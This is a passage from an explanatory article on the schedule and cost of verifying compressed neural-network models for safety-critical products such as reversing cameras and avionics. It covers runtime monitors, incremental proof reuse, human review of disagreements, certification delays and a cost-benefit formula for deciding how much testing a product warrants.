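| Device | Set up the test bench and the heat test | Measure speed, memory use and temperature |
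| Monitor | Choose sensors, write and test the software | Reset thresholds and count how many of this build's errors it catches |
| Approval | Agree on the method | Submit the new results |

A monitor takes time to build but can reduce the work needed after each retraining. *Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components* (2020) scores several designs for workload, where a higher score means more work. A design with a separate monitor scores 2 for initial development and 1 after each retraining, because the team only has to test that the parts still work together. A design with three or more independent versions of the function scores 3 and 2. These scores are expert judgements, not measured days. For a compressed model, a score of 1 is too low if the monitor relies on the model's confidence, because the team must also choose a new threshold.

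### Computer time, staff time and waiting for approval

Computers can run most of the tests overnight. Kadadekar's safety tests took about 40 minutes per build, and Q-realign's repair took about as long. The proof for ACAS Xu's safe speed range took 32 minutes, while the exact solvers for the hybrid controller took two to three days. Computer time becomes the main obstacle only for the hardest proofs, such as those that ANITI expected to take over a year.

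Reusing the original model's proof can shorten this time, especially after mild compression. *Incremental Verification of Neural Networks* (2023) presents IVAN, a tool that starts from the way an earlier proof divided the problem into cases. On the ACAS Xu networks, IVAN was 9.5 times as fast as verifying from scratch after 16-bit quantization, but only 3.1 times as fast after 8-bit quantization. On image networks at 8 bits, it was 1.25 to 2.02 times as fast. When the researchers randomly changed every weight by 10 per cent, reusing the proof was slower than starting again for four of the five networks.

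*MUC-G4* reports larger average speedups of 14.1 times for quantized networks and 9.2 times for pruned ones, but the baseline is the paper's own plain solver. In three of the pruned cases, the method was much slower than that solver. *Uncovering the Limits of Proof Sharing for Neural Networks* (2026) found that a tool that reused parts of proofs was at most 2.10 times as fast as one that didn't. Even a large speedup may not shorten the project. In the 16-bit ACAS Xu test, IVAN cut the time for the harder properties from 305 seconds to 32, a saving of less than five minutes.

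Staff time is harder to reduce. *RiskBlend* (2026), which studies tests of updated classifiers, notes that running the model takes few resources and that checking whether its answers are correct takes the most. A team with a compressed model already has labels for its test images, so it needs people for this checking mainly when it compares the original and compressed models on unlabelled images and someone has to review the disagreements. At the rates Hu and colleagues measured with CoreML, 100,000 images would produce 1,810 disagreements at 8 bits and 70 at 16 bits. At one minute per disagreement, the review would take almost four working days at 8 bits and just over an hour at 16 bits.

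Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel describe a similar contrast between computer and staff time in *Toward Design Assurance of Machine-Learning Airborne Systems*. They trained a network to find airport signs in camera images. Their software produced about 30 labelled images a minute from a flight simulator, or 1,000 in just over half an hour. They labelled only about 50 real images by hand, because a full test on real images can be very expensive. They aimed to demonstrate the method, and 50 images would be too few for a real product. The network had to detect at least 95 per cent of signs, and to show this with 95 per cent confidence, it would need to detect 59 independent signs without a miss.

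The time an authority needs for approval is the hardest part to predict. Dalla Corte (2026), in *Safety Process for AI-based Application*, a thesis written with Leonardo's helicopter division, says it is still unclear which methods are practical and meet aviation's safety standards. EASA started the MLEAP research project to identify such methods and streamline approval. The project published its final report in May 2024, but the formal rules are still unfinished, so a team has few past approvals to estimate the wait from.

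Approval can also become a recurring cost. *RISC-V Functional Safety for Autonomous Automotive Systems* (2026), a study of processors for self-driving cars, includes a separate term in its cost model for recertifying the system after software updates. The model is theoretical and is not based on measured costs.

### A schedule formula

The team can compress and verify builds first and then create the monitor, or do both at the same time:

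days in sequence = rounds × (days to compress + days to verify) + days to build the monitor

days alongside = the larger of rounds × (days to compress + days to verify) and days to build the monitor

Suppose, using invented figures, that compression takes 2 days, verification takes 10 and building the monitor takes 30. If the third build is the first to pass, three rounds of compression and verification followed by the monitor take 3 × 12 + 30 = 66 days. If other engineers build the monitor during those rounds, the work takes 36 days, because the rounds take longer than the monitor.

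Both plans need 66 days of staff time. The shorter plan works best for a monitor that doesn't depend on the final build, such as one that uses the parking sensors. The team still has to test the final build and the monitor together. If that takes 5 days, the plans' total durations rise to 71 and 41 days.

The next table leaves out those 5 days and shows how the time at which a failure appears changes the total.

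| What happens | Days in sequence | Days alongside |
|---|---|---|
| The third build passes | 66 | 36 |
| The third build fails on the last day of verification, and the fourth passes | 78 | 48 |
| The third build passes, but the monitor misses the same children as the model, so the team builds another | 96 | 66 |
| The first two builds fail on the first day of verification, and the third passes | 48 | 30 |

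The last row shows why the team should start with the quick tests that builds are most likely to fail. Finding the two bad builds early saves 18 days if the builds and the monitor are done in sequence, but only 6 if they are done in parallel, because the monitor then takes longer than the builds.

A failure during approval adds the most time. If an authority needs 60 days to review the results and starts again after any change, a fault it finds on the last day adds 12 days for a new build and 60 for another review.

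The number of rounds is also uncertain. If each build has a one-in-three chance of passing, the team needs three rounds on average, but there is a 30 per cent chance that the first three builds all fail. NASA's guidance on estimating software tests lists the cycle of testing and fixing as one of the most common pitfalls. It adds that estimates usually leave out the time for writing test reports, and that doubling the number of people doesn't halve the time.

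### What real projects have measured

As a rule of thumb, NASA expects integration and testing to take 22 to 40 per cent of the schedule for flight software, about 25 per cent for mostly new ground software, and about 16 per cent for ground data software that reuses a lot of earlier work. Reuse may help less with a compressed model, because most of its weights differ from the original's even though its task is the same.

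Figures from the aviation industry also suggest that verification takes up a large part of a project. In a survey of European avionics companies, ten respondents estimated that verification and certification took 40 per cent of the project budget on average. One project to write fly-by-wire software, which controls an aircraft in flight, had its largest team, of 55 people, during verification. It took 54 months from start to certification, compared with the 31 months given by a standard estimating formula. The project had to meet the strictest level of DO-178C, the main standard for aircraft software, and 43 of the 71 objectives at that level concern verification.

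These figures are for whole projects with conventional software, so they don't measure how much time a compressed model adds. They are still a reason to question a plan that allows only a few per cent of the schedule for verification, because these projects needed a much larger share.

The amount of work also depends on what the model does. Dmitriev and colleagues consider three uses for their airport sign network. If it only reads signs aloud to the pilot, it needs assurance level D, the lowest with any safety requirements. If it watches for "do not enter" signs and brakes the aircraft, it needs level C, and if it steers an aircraft without a pilot, it needs level B or A. The team could meet the level D objectives for developing and verifying the network, but found that some checks required at level C, such as showing that tests have exercised the software's whole structure, don't suit neural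 networks. A monitor that contains a neural network may therefore take longer to approve than an advisory system that uses the same network.

There also seem to be no public figures for how long it takes to validate a monitor, but the earlier example allows a rough estimate. It needed 59,000 manoeuvres to collect 59 errors of the camera model. Ten test cars that each reverse 200 times a day would need about 30 days, the same time the illustrative team spent building the monitor. If the cars record both the camera and the parking sensors, the team can replay the recordings for each new build instead of repeating the manoeuvres, although someone still has to check which of the new build's answers are wrong.

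### Ways to save time

In the example, each round the team avoids saves 12 days of work. The team can make several builds, compare them with a short automatic test on a separate set of images, and put only the best one through full verification. It can also ship the same build to all its customers. If three versions of the car's computer need different builds, the team has to repeat the whole cycle for each one.

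Automated regression tests, which repeat earlier tests to check whether a change has broken anything, save time only if the team uses them often enough. Suppose the automation takes 12 days to write and, by speeding up verification, shortens each development round from 12 days to 6. Three rounds then take 12 + 3 × 6 = 30 days instead of 36, but a single round takes 18 days instead of 12. NASA warns that automation may not pay off for a one-time effort. It probably will for a product with regular software updates.

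The team can't safely skip any of these tests the way programmers often do. For ordinary software, tools can trace which parts depend on an edited line and repeat only the tests for those parts. *Regression Test Selection for Updated Capability Modules in Compositional ML Systems* (2026) points out that this doesn't work for a retrained model, because its behaviour changes without any edit to the code. The same is true of quantization. It is better to run every test automatically and decide which results a person should check first. *RiskBlend* ranks inputs by combining four signals, including how the model's versions behaved on them. A simpler way to start is to check disagreements and small decision margins first.

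Compressing the model less leaves fewer changed answers to inspect in each round, and may also reduce the number of rounds. This is the easiest way to save time if the device has enough memory.

Using a bigger chip can remove the need for compression, but the added cost grows with the number of products. Suppose the bigger chip costs 6 euros more per car and saves 30 days of work at 800 euros a day, or 24,000 euros. It is then the cheaper option for fewer than 4,000 cars. For a million cars it would add 6 million euros, and compression would be much cheaper even if it took several more rounds of work. The original model would still need tests on the bigger chip.

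The team could also train a small model from the start. It then has only one model to verify, and compression can't introduce new failures. But the small model may be less accurate than a compressed large one. The team also has no original model to use as a reference for unlabelled images, so it may have to label more of them by hand. This option is most attractive when the team knows the device's limits before training begins.

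### When full verification costs too much

Many compressed models do harmless jobs, and most lightly compressed ones behave almost exactly like their originals. Ten days of tests for an app that sorts holiday photographs may cost more than any error the app could make. Aviation also uses assurance levels to match the amount of work to the risk. *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) accepts that some development steps could become optional if a team can show without them that the model works correctly and safely.

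On the other hand, *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) considers extra checks almost certainly necessary after any change to a learned component, including regression tests to show that the new version performs as well as the old one. That is sensible for the autonomous systems it covers. For other products, a team can compare the cost of a test with what the test is likely to save:

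expected saving = chance of a serious new failure × chance that the test finds it × extra cost if users find it first

The figures in this table are again illustrative, with a day of work costing 800 euros.

| Product and test | Cost of test (€) | Chance of failure | Chance of finding it | Extra cost if users find it (€) | Expected saving (€) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photo app, ten-day test | 8,000 | 20% | 80% | 10,000 | 1,600 |
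| Photo app, one-day test | 800 | 20% | 50% | 10,000 | 1,000 |
| Reversing camera, ten-day test | 8,000 | 1% | 80% | 20 million | 160,000 |

The photo team should skip the ten-day test but spend a day comparing the two models. The camera team should run the full test even though its build is much less likely to have a serious failure. Its test would be worth running as long as the chance of such a failure was above one in 2,000.

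Delaying a release can also cost money. If the compressed model replaces an older one whose errors cause 20,000 euros of damage a day, waiting ten days for the full test costs 200,000 euros, more than the test is likely to save. The camera team could prevent this damage by switching off the faulty function while it tests the new build.

The chance of failure is the least certain number in the calculation. Nine of Kadadekar's 45 compressed chat models, or 20 per cent, were the hidden failures described earlier. Some of those models were very heavily compressed, so the rate may be lower for a typical product. Even so, a 40-minute safety test is short enough that skipping it would rarely make sense for a chat model.

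The calculation also has to include harm to people outside the company. A lender that counts only its own losses will test too little, because when its quantized model wrongly rejects an applicant, the lender loses some interest but the applicant may lose a home.
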